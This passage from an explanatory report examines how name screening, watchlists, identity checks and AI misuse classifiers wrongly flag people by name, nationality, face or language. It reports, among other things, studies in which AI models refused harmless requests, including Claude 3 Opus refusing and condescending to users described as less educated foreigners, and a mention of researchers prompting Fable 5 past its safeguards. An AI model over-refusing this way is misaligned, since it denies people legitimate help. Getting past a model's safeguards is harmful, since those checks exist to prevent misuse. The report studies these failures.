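Sinnar also counted about 6,420 names on the list in August 2006, including aliases and alternative spellings. About 43% fell under terrorism programmes, 36% under drug trafficking programmes, 9% under the Cuba embargo and 6% under sanctions on the former Iraqi government. She concluded that most names were, or appeared to be, Muslim, Middle Eastern or Latino. That is plausible given the programmes, but she did not sort the names by origin. The balance has since shifted towards Russian and Chinese names.

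More recent evidence comes from SentiLink, which sells its own matching system. Writing for the company, Puranam (2025) reported in *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?* that SentiLink had reviewed samples of alerts from older systems and estimated that 98–99% were wrong. Persona's chief executive gave a similar figure, more than 99%, for his own clients. Puranam also said that software disproportionately flags names like Mohamed, Kim and Alvarez, but gave no rates for these or any other names.

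He described an executive called Manny Alvarez, whose new employer, the lender Affirm, rejected his loan application on his first day at work. Its system had wrongly matched him to Manuel Alvarez Aguirre, a Cuban official under sanctions. Alvarez could get the mistake fixed quickly because he worked there.

### Surveys of Muslim bank customers

The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), a research organisation that studies American Muslims, used a 2022 poll for *Banking While Muslim*. Pollsters asked the general public, plus additional samples of Muslims and Jews, whether they had ever had difficulties with a US bank or financial institution. Muslims were the most likely faith group to say yes.

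More than a quarter of the Muslims surveyed had faced such difficulties, according to ISPU's *Crackdown Déjà Vu?* (2024). It gives 40% for trouble opening a personal account and 30% for having one suspended or closed. Both figures are higher than the share who had any difficulty, so they must be shares of the Muslims who reported difficulties. On that reading, roughly one in ten of the Muslims surveyed had trouble opening a personal account.

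The poll measured trouble with banks, and false matches are only one possible cause of it. A bank may close an account because of a transfer abroad, a credit record or an employee's prejudice, and may not say why. In ISPU's *Institutional Islamophobia*, 24% of Muslims who had faced difficulties said a bank had told them that a particular word in a payment looked suspicious, compared with 4% among the general public. That gap concerns the words attached to a payment, and a person with any name can set off a keyword filter. One business owner told HuffPost that banks had frozen his account several times and flagged his students' payments to the government, and that some students stopped taking his courses as a result.

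The evidence from Britain is thinner. The Muslim Charities Forum, working with the University of Aberdeen, surveyed 19 Muslim charities. Buaras, in *UK Muslim charities face discriminatory debanking crisis, report warns of humanitarian fallout*, reported that 13 of them (68%) had difficulty opening accounts and eight (42%) had lost banking services. The survey had no comparison group of other aid charities. Banks may also treat a charity as risky because it sends money to war zones, regardless of its trustees' names.

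### Watchlists at borders and airports

Governments have published more figures on false matches than banks have, but none broken down by name or ethnicity. The earliest are in *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The report examined the Terrorist Screening Center, an FBI-run unit that keeps the terrorist watchlist and decides doubtful matches. Between December 2003 and January 2006, border officers, airlines, visa staff and police sent the centre tens of thousands of possible matches, and about half were false.

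That half is a poor guide to the original name checks, because officers and airlines had already dismissed the easy cases by comparing birth dates. They kept no readily available statistics on how many they dismissed. The centre saw only the matches they could not settle or that looked correct. GAO thought the total number of wrong matches was probably a small fraction of everyone screened, since US border officers handled 431 million crossings in a single year.

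A false match usually meant delay. Wrongly matched passengers could not check in online or at a kiosk because an airline employee had to look at their documents first, and some missed their flights. At the border, officers could hold them for several hours to question and search them. In December 2004 and again in May 2005, an international flight bound for the United States had to land elsewhere because of a possible match with the No Fly List, and both matches turned out to be false.

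Officials already suspected that one formula might not suit all names, and the centre had set up a working group to study, among other things, which algorithms worked best for particular categories of names. When GAO published its review, the group had no target date for its guidance. If the group had published its results, they might have provided the audit by name type that is still missing.

At that time each airline compared its own passengers with the No Fly List and the Selectee List, which marks people for extra searches. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the matching between January 2009 and November 2010 with a system called Secure Flight. Airlines had to send the TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex. The software matches these details against the lists, then clears people who give a number showing that the government has already checked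 them. Analysts review the remaining matches, and any passenger they cannot clear has to show identification at the airport.

GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) gives the results as monthly ranges for two fiscal years:

| Share of passengers | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by the software (domestic, estimated) | 0.08–0.12% | 0.07–0.09% |
| Wrongly matched after review | 0.0015–0.0023% | 0.0017–0.0026% |

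Even the highest final rate is about one passenger in 38,000. Domestic flights carried 658 million passengers in the year to January 2006, so these rates would mean roughly 10,000 to 17,000 wrongly matched trips. The same person can account for many of them.

The overall rate also limits how often any one group could be wrongly matched. Even if every wrongly matched passenger belonged to a community that makes up 1% of passengers, an overall rate of 0.0026% would mean a rate of 0.26% for that community, or about one trip in 385. That would be a hundred times the average and a serious burden on frequent flyers, but only about half the rate at which TransUnion flagged people using exact names alone, which was one in 200. The comparison is rough because the lists differ and TransUnion's figure counts people, while the TSA's counts trips.

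Nobody can say how much of this came from adding birth dates and sex, because no comparable rate exists for the years when airlines did the matching. Tests between November 2004 and April 2005 suggested that extra details could reduce false matches, though the TSA wanted to know when adding more would stop helping. Most of the reduction should come from birth dates. Sex adds little when a first name already reveals it, but it helps with unisex names such as Zhang Wei.

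The TSA's false positive rate covers only two lists. In April 2011 Secure Flight began using the Expanded Selectee List, which covers everyone else on the terrorist watchlist whose entry has a full name and birth date. Secure Flight also uses lists that the TSA draws up from travel patterns and intelligence, and the people on them may not be suspected of terrorism. The TSA did not know how many passengers it had wrongly matched to these additional lists. A wrongly matched passenger would typically be patted down and have their bags searched without learning why.

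GAO also found that the TSA had no timely and reliable record of the listed people Secure Flight had failed to spot. The TSA took more than six months to compile these errors, and the result was incomplete. This finding therefore does not show that the TSA was undercounting harmless passengers who were wrongly matched, except on the lists its false positive rate left out.

### The exposed No Fly List

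The US government does not publish the No Fly List, so outsiders could only guess whose names were on it. In January 2023 a Swiss hacker, maia arson crimew, found a 2019 copy on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional US airline. It had more than 1.5 million entries with names and birth dates, but many were aliases or alternative spellings, so it covered far fewer people.

In *Twenty Years Too Many* (2023), the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights organisation, concluded that 98.3% of the watchlist entries, more than 1.47 million, were Muslim names, and that over 350,000 contained some spelling of Mohamed, Ali or Mahmoud. The files do not give anyone's religion, so CAIR inferred it from the names. Arab Christians share some of those names, and a person with ten recorded spellings counts ten times. CAIR was also campaigning against the watchlist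 when it published the figures. These limitations probably don't change the broad picture, because even a large classification error would leave Muslim names in an overwhelming majority.

A list like that can raise the false match rate for people with common Muslim names even when the software checks birth dates. Suppose 200 entries share a full name but have different birth dates, spread evenly over 33 years, or about 12,000 days. If the software requires the exact date, a harmless man with that name has about a 1.7% chance (200 in 12,000) of matching an entry. If it accepts any date in the same year, he is almost certain to match, because the entries would cover nearly every year. With only one entry under his name, his chance would be about 0.01% for the exact date and 3% for the year.

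The real chances of a false match depend on how many entries share each name and how far apart two dates can be and still match, and the TSA does not publish its matching rules. CAIR's count therefore shows which passengers are most exposed to false matches, but finding out how many of them the TSA has stopped by mistake would require passenger records. The TSA's overall rate suggests that the number is small at the last stage of the check.

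### Children on Canada's list

Canada's no-fly programme worked more like the old American one, with airlines comparing names themselves. At the end of 2015 Sulemaan Ahmed, a father from Markham, Ontario, posted a photograph of an airport screen showing that his six-year-old son Adam needed extra security clearance. Adam had had the same trouble since he was a baby. Other parents with similar stories formed a group, No Fly List Kids, which heard from more than a hundred families.

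These complaints don't give an error rate, because parents whose children had no trouble had no reason to write in. But they are unusually clear evidence of false matches. When an adult's name is in dispute, there can be some doubt about whether the government really suspects him, but no one suspected a six-year-old, and a birth date would have cleared him at once. The families who spoke publicly were mostly Muslim, though the group attracted others too, and the Canadian government did not publish a breakdown of whom its airlines had stopped. The government took over the matching from the airlines in November 2020 and introduced a travel number for people whose names cause false matches.

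### Names nobody has measured

Complaints, court cases, a survey of banking troubles and a leaked list all suggest that screening wrongly matches people with Arabic and other Muslim names. The evidence for people with Spanish names is the TransUnion case, complaints and the make-up of OFAC's list. No working sanctions or no-fly system has a published false positive rate for either group.

There is even less evidence about other groups. SentiLink's warning about J. Kim covers Korean names but gives no figure. The design of the laboratory test of Chinese professors' names partly produced the gap it found. Russian and Iranian names became far more common on OFAC's list after most of these complaints, lawsuits and audits, and no comparable evidence has followed. Pakistani names share many but not all features with Arab names, and the ISPU figures group all Muslims together. When Saad Ali Muhammad,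 a Black American with an Arabic name, tried to buy a used car in Chicago, his credit report listed Osama bin Laden. Someone like him may face a different mix of software errors and human suspicion from an Iranian immigrant, but no survey or audit separates the two groups.

All of this evidence is indirect for AI services. Persona's chief executive says that OpenAI's check compares a name, a birth date and a country, which makes it more like Secure Flight than like TransUnion's name-only product. If so, false matches should be rare overall, but we don't know how they are spread among names, as is also true at the TSA. Under TransUnion's exact-name rule, Omar Khalil would have received an alert if a listed man of any age had shared his first and last names. At OpenAI, his birth year of 1988 should prevent most of these false matches, unless the list entry has no birth date.

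## What happens when access depends on nationality or identity documents?

Comparing birth dates can clear Omar Khalil when software mistakes him for a man on a sanctions list, but it cannot help him if a rule excludes his country or nationality. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a rule on two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not tell which users the rule covered, so it cut off everyone.

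### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, effective immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

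The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave a broader reason in the letter, which Reuters obtained. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models.

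The ban nevertheless covered Canadians and Portuguese as fully as Russians. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Suppose 100 million of the models' users were foreign and 10,000 of them worked for hostile intelligence services. As a screening test, the rule would have had a precision of 0.01% and would still have missed any American working for the same services.

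The directive also rested on a disputed reading of export law. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a chatbot qualifies, because the user receives answers but not the model's code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay disputes this because the same rules do not treat sharing a program's compiled code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

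Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Because the exemption covered foreign employees, Anthropic could restore access to an approved organisation without finding out anyone's nationality. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

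On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

At least one customer blamed the directive for a longer suspension. In the forum post *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 described losing a paid account on 17 June after more than two years. Anthropic's email cited "suspicious signals" and a possible breach of its supported country policy. Amir6 suspected the cause was having used Fable 5 for a couple of hours. The timing fits, but Anthropic had already switched the model off for everyone five days earlier, and its country policy is separate from the directive. The post is unverified, and Amir6, like most people in this position,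 had to guess at the reason.

### Citizenship, residence and location

A passport shows citizenship but not where someone lives, and legal rules often depend on immigration status, which is distinct from both.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security counts students, tourists and business visitors in the United States as foreign nationals, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It does not count permanent residents or people with refugee status or asylum, whatever passport they hold. Anthropic's regional policy instead depends on whether a person is in a supported country. The table applies both rules to four invented people.

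| Person | June 2026 directive | Anthropic's regional policy | Country on passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian student at a US university | Barred | Allowed | India |
| Iranian with asylum in the US | Not barred | Allowed | Iran, if they have a passport |
| Russian engineer on a visa in New Zealand | Barred | Allowed | Russia |
| French consultant living in Shanghai | Barred | Not allowed | France |

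A company that used passports to enforce the regional policy would wrongly refuse the Iranian and the Russian, and wrongly admit the French consultant. Migrants are the most likely to be harmed by these errors, because most people who have never moved live in the country that issued their passport.

Asking for identity documents in June would not have solved Anthropic's problem either. A US passport would have been enough to grant someone access, but many Americans don't have one, and an ordinary US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. A Mexican passport would not have shown whether its owner was a US permanent resident, whom the directive did not cover. To apply the rule accurately, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from millions of people.

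Employers would have had to do some of this work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggested that companies identify which of their users were foreign nationals and whether those users could reach the models indirectly, such as through a sales tool that forwards requests to Claude. An employer following that advice might find it simplest to bar all foreign staff from such tools, including permanent residents whom the directive never covered.

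### Russian and Chinese passports

In October 2026 Russian citizens complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts as soon as they uploaded their passports to Persona. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic lists as supported. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before closing his account and gave no explanation. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

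Anthropic's published policy lists supported countries and regions, and Russia and China are not among them. Meduza found nothing in the policy about citizenship. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza's story ran on 29 October. A day later, Tech Times UK noted that no independently verified evidence showed that nationality alone had caused the closures.

Several explanations fit the complaints. Anthropic may assume that someone with a Russian passport lives in Russia unless other evidence shows otherwise. Meduza reported that the closures affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, and the New Zealand subscriber had a visa but not permanent residence. If that assumption caused the closures, the company is mistaken about where these people live.

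The accounts' history could also explain the bans. Anthropic's help page on verification lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after an ID check. Someone who signed up in Moscow through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) and later moved to Georgia would still have broken that rule. Earlier in October, Anthropic had reportedly blocked users in Russia who reached Claude through VPNs, so it was probably looking for such accounts. But the letter to the user in Georgia cited the Usage Policy, which covers what people do with Claude, and didn't mention location.

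The complaints can't settle which explanation is right or, like those from the Canadian families, how often such cases happen.

Reports from Chinese users are more mixed. China is also off the supported list, yet some people passed verification with Chinese passports. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), in which the small news site EconoTimes collected users' posts, described one subscriber whose passport passed review but who later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Others kept using Claude. These reports suggest that Anthropic did not refuse every passport from an unsupported country. The passport may be one signal among several, or enforcement may have tightened during those weeks.

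Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or closures by 12 November, according to EconoTimes. A revised Usage Policy took effect that day, and Russian media reported that the company would start cutting off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) noted that the rule dated from 2025. It appears in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars organisations controlled by companies based in unsupported regions, including through ownership of more than 50%, wherever those organisations operate.

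The 2025 rule depends on who owns the employer, so it stops a Canadian at the Toronto subsidiary of a Chinese company from using Claude through that job, but not a Chinese citizen at a Canadian-owned company. Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist. That argument is much weaker for a software developer who left Russia and works for a New Zealand firm, so Anthropic would need a different justification if it does count citizenship against individual users.

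### Slack's closures in 2018

A company can disproportionately affect people of one nationality without knowing its users' nationalities. In December 2018 the workplace messaging service Slack sent emails citing US sanctions and closed accounts of people with links to Iran, including some who lived in Canada and the United States. Slack had updated its system for working out locations from IP addresses, and the system linked the accounts to an embargoed country.

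Slack apologised within days and restored most of the accounts. It said it had not acted on nationality or ethnicity and held no information about either. That may well be true, but a person who has connected from Iran is far more likely to be Iranian than a person picked at random. Suppose that 20% of Iranian Canadians and 0.1% of other Canadians had opened Slack while visiting Iran. A system that closed every such account would affect Iranian Canadians at 200 times the rate of other Canadians, even though its rule was based only on location.

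Slack said that in future it would block connections from embargoed countries but leave the account open, so someone who spends two weeks with relatives in Tehran would regain access on leaving. The same policy would protect the Russian who signed up in Moscow and later emigrated, if account history explains the Claude closures. But it would also let back in anyone who hides their location well enough, so companies that fear systematic evasion may prefer permanent bans.

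### When the selfie does not match the document

Some people with acceptable passports fail identity checks because the software doesn't match their selfie to their passport photograph. To measure how often this kind of check goes wrong, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people try five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. They did the study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*, for the US General Services Administration.

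Two products treated all groups alike within the study's margin of error, but that test was fairly loose. One of the two rejected 10.5% of genuine people, give or take 4.5 percentage points, so a group could have a rejection rate of 14%, a third above the average, and still count as treated equally. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often.

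Retries help less than they would if each attempt failed independently, because a person whose passport photograph is ten years old, or whose phone takes poor pictures in dim light, has the same problem every time. If failures were independent and happened 10.5% of the time, only about one person in 860 would fail three times in a row. Retaking the photograph in better light, as Anthropic suggests, would help with the phone's poor pictures but not with the old passport photograph.

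The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has run much larger tests, though of face-comparison algorithms rather than whole identity checks. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. The images were police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings.

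The study's most quoted finding is that the rate of false matches, where an algorithm wrongly identifies two different people as the same person, often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With good application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese-made algorithms, however, did well on East Asian faces. Women had higher rates than men, though this difference was smaller than the one between regions.

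A user trying to prove who they are is harmed when the algorithm wrongly decides that two photographs of them show different people. The gaps between groups were much smaller for this error than for false matches, often below a factor of three, and they depended on the algorithm and the photographs. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest error rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean did, especially older people. The researchers attributed the difference partly to image quality, since police took the mugshots with a standard setup designed to photograph all skin tones well. Selfies taken at home are probably closer to the border photographs, which is a reason to worry about darker-skinned users in particular.

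Some Persona clients, though reportedly not OpenAI, can use face comparison to settle doubtful list matches. The larger gap matters there because an algorithm with the pattern NIST found would fail to clear Nigerian or Chinese people who share a name with someone on the list far more often than Polish people who do.

Neither study includes results for a product under Persona's name, and Fatima and colleagues did not identify the five products. The NIST tests are seven years old and did not use selfies. The error rates Claude and ChatGPT users face today could therefore be higher or lower.

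An identity check with equal error rates could still produce unequal refusals, because companies ask only some users to take it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic may ask after someone connects from an unsupported region, which Russian and Chinese emigrants visiting their families are likely to do. If it asks 5% of the harmless users in one group and 1% in another, and the check wrongly rejects 3% of those asked in each, the first group loses 15 of every 10,000 harmless users and the second loses three. A study of the check alone would find the same error rate for both groups.

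### People without an acceptable document

Some people can't take Anthropic's identity check because they lack an accepted document. The company accepts photo identification from most countries, which implies that it refuses documents from some, though its help page doesn't list them. It also refuses photocopies, scans, digital identity cards and temporary paper documents. These rules make forgery harder, but they exclude people for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

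An asylum seeker whose only current document is a temporary paper certificate would fail Anthropic's identity check, even in a supported country whose government issued the certificate. So would a young person who has only a digital driving licence. Refugees often have expired passports, because renewing one can mean asking the government they fled for help. Many can instead get a travel document from the country that took them in. It is a government-issued photo document, so it appears to meet Anthropic's rules, but the help page doesn't mention it.

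The page advises people whose document is rejected to try another one. That is easy for someone who has a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card, but a refugee may have handed in their passport when claiming asylum and may not yet be allowed to drive.

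## Do misuse classifiers make more mistakes in some languages?

After a person passes the checks on name, location and documents, a misuse classifier still scans their messages, and it may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Suppose Omar Khalil asks Claude for help with code comments in English, letters to the Lisbon tax office in Portuguese and messages to his parents in Arabic.

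Researchers have found that smaller classifiers make clearly more mistakes in some languages than in others, while most of the strongest models show small or no gaps. They have not been able to test the classifiers that AI companies use to ban people. Many studies also measure refusals, where a chatbot declines to answer. A refusal is less serious for the user than a misuse flag because it doesn't necessarily count against their account.

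### How a classifier learns and where it draws the line

A company trains a classifier on messages labelled as harmless or as breaches of the rules, adjusting the model until breaches get high scores and harmless messages get low ones. It then picks a threshold, say 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags every message that scores above it. As with name screening, a lower threshold catches more breaches but also flags more harmless messages.

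Labelled examples are scarce in most languages, so developers often translate English ones. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety classifier meant for 100 languages. Its developers sorted the languages into clusters, chose 13 with plenty of available text, one or two from each cluster, and machine-translated their training data into those. For the other 87, the classifier relies on similarities with the 13.

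Translated training data can teach a classifier to treat a language's script as a sign of misuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a message's score. A classifier could learn this if, for example, most of the Amharic in its training data consisted of translated threats. The HaloGuard developers designed part of their training data to remove the shortcut.

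The threshold can cause error rates to differ between languages even when the training went well. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and 0.1% of harmless English messages score above it, compared with 0.3% in another language. If 95% of the company's test messages are in English and the rest are in the other language, the overall false positive rate is 0.11%, and the threshold looks fine.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studied a general text classifier that passes uncertain cases to people. It recommends setting the threshold and reporting results separately for each language. This requires software that identifies the language, which works less well for languages with little training text.

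*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined the internals of language models in 23 languages. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly reliably in most languages, but their harmfulness scores shifted between languages with a lot of training text and languages with little. A cut-off that suits English can therefore be wrong for Somali, even if the model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Somali.

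### Dialects, loanwords and local topics

A single threshold for "Arabic" would still treat many dialects as one. A classifier trained mostly on formal Arabic or Egyptian posts learns from fewer examples of the Arabic that Palestinians write. English has the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American Language in reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training and so influence what it later refuses.

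Loanwords can cause errors when a word means something different in the language that borrowed it. The Arabic *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", appears in Turkish as *şehit*, which Turks commonly use for soldiers and police officers killed on duty. A classifier that has mostly seen the word in praise of attackers may flag a Turkish death notice or a mention of a man named Shahid.

Swear words can also lead models to make mistakes. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which models sometimes refuse by mistake. Spanish had high rates of false refusal and the highest share of swear words, over 30% for one model, compared with roughly 4–8% in French. The researchers concluded that the models were reacting to the words themselves in Spanish and misreading the meaning in French.

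Some people also have more reason to write about dangerous subjects. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages about war and 0.08% of all other harmless messages, whatever the language. If 2% of one group's harmless messages are about war, its false positive rate is about 0.1%. If another group has relatives in a war zone and 24% of its harmless messages are about war, its rate is about 0.3%. The second group's harmless messages are wrongly flagged about three times as often, even though the classifier is equally accurate for both groups on any given topic.

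### Tests with harmless requests

The cleanest measurement comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026). A guard is a model that checks what an AI agent is about to do, such as sending an email or making a payment, and blocks the action if it looks unsafe. The researchers took 1,220 such actions, 868 of them safe, and translated the user's request into five languages while keeping everything else the same. Any change in the guard's decision therefore came from the translation or from random variation, which they measured separately.

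The table covers six of the 19 guards and shows how the share of safe actions each one blocked differed from its share in English, in percentage points. Several of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

| Guard | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B (run by the researchers) | +0.6 | +0.2 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
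| TS-Guard | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nemotron blocked about 43 more of the 868 safe actions when the request was in Amharic than when it was in English. It blocked almost as many extra actions in German, which has far more training text than Amharic, and slightly fewer in Swahili than in English. ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe actions in every language except English. So a guard can make more mistakes in some languages without following a simple pattern.

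The results for the two strongest models are reassuring, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's may not carry over to misuse classifiers. It made the same decisions when the researchers hid the user's request, so it was judging the action alone. A misuse classifier often can't do that, because it has only the user's words. Claude Sonnet 5's results are better evidence, but only for German, French and Turkish.

Studies of refusals give mixed results, even for the same language. *PowerBench* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which five models were asked to translate criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two of them refused often, and their refusal rates differed between the languages.

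*HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. Those are only 14 refusals, but it made only about 16 across all nine languages. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Over 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers suspect that safety training, which companies do mostly in English, made GPT-5.2 sensitive to particular English phrases.

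These findings are compatible if safety training in English makes a model better at recognising harm in English but also makes it overreact to certain English words. In another language, the model may miss the equivalent words, or it may fail to identify what the user wants and refuse as a precaution. Which happens more often seems to depend on the model and the subject.

In poorly supported languages, the more common error is failing to catch harmful requests. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models, all from 2024 or earlier, 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. The models refused 83–100% of the English prompts and 5–60% of the Somali ones. The study of 23 languages also found that models mostly erred by answering harmful requests, though they refused an average of 9.8% of harmless ones in languages with little training text.

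A company that learns its classifier misses threats in Somali may lower the threshold for flagging Somali text, which can lead to more wrong flags. A bank might similarly lower its matching threshold for Arabic names after learning that its software misses them. *PowerBench* notes a similar tradeoff in earlier English tests, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones.

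### Users who appear foreign or less fluent

A model may also treat people differently within one language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each English multiple-choice question. The questions came from two standard sets, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science. Only the description changed, so a model that refused one user and answered another was reacting to the description.

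| Model | Refusals with no description | Refusals for less educated foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. It sometimes explained that the question seemed beyond the person's life experience. It also declined to discuss topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and weapons with less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it discussed them with others. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

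The researchers had a language model write most of the user descriptions and admit that these may exaggerate. Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, though a chatbot with memory may build up a similar profile from earlier conversations. Anthropic has also replaced the 2024 model several times, so the study is weak evidence of how current classifiers behave. It is still a good reason to test them, because GPT-4's results show that the effect was avoidable even then.

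For account bans, it matters whether a classifier or a reviewer would rate the same message as more dangerous because its author seemed to be Iranian. The study did not test classifiers. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, so a bias in the chatbot could carry over to them, but special instructions or further training could also remove it.

### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

The best-documented case on a real platform comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which had access to internal data and staff and published its findings in September 2022.

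BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it did not wrongly flag Hebrew posts this way, but more hate speech in Hebrew stayed up. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the training data came from reviewers who did not always understand it. Meta also may not have sent posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. On peak days, reviewers faced up to ten times the usual number of cases.

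Meta's list of banned organisations added to the gap. The list partly reflects US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups, and Meta punished praise of listed organisations more severely than most other breaches. Hamas is on the list and governs Gaza, so Palestinians discussing their own government were more likely to break the rule and to receive the harsher penalty, even for posts Meta had misread.

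One of Meta's errors was a false match like those in sanctions screening. A contractor's employee was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results.

Each wrong removal also added a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes made the user's posts harder to find. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but strikes remained for people who never appealed.

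BSR found no evidence of deliberate discrimination, but it could not calculate a false positive rate because nobody knew how many Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Wrong removals per user show which group bore more errors, but Arabic speakers may have posted more about the fighting. BSR did not publish the underlying numbers because the data were not reliable enough.

In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), Meta's human rights director accepted ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. Meta promised to study six more and declined one. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. Meta (2023) later reported that Facebook now made accounts temporarily read-only from the seventh strike instead of the second. Meta also decided to add software that recognises Arabic dialects.

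In *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a letter sent on 30 October, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and 11 others accused Meta of still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. The next month, Meta began sending Arabic posts first to reviewers likely to understand the dialect, as BSR had recommended two years earlier.

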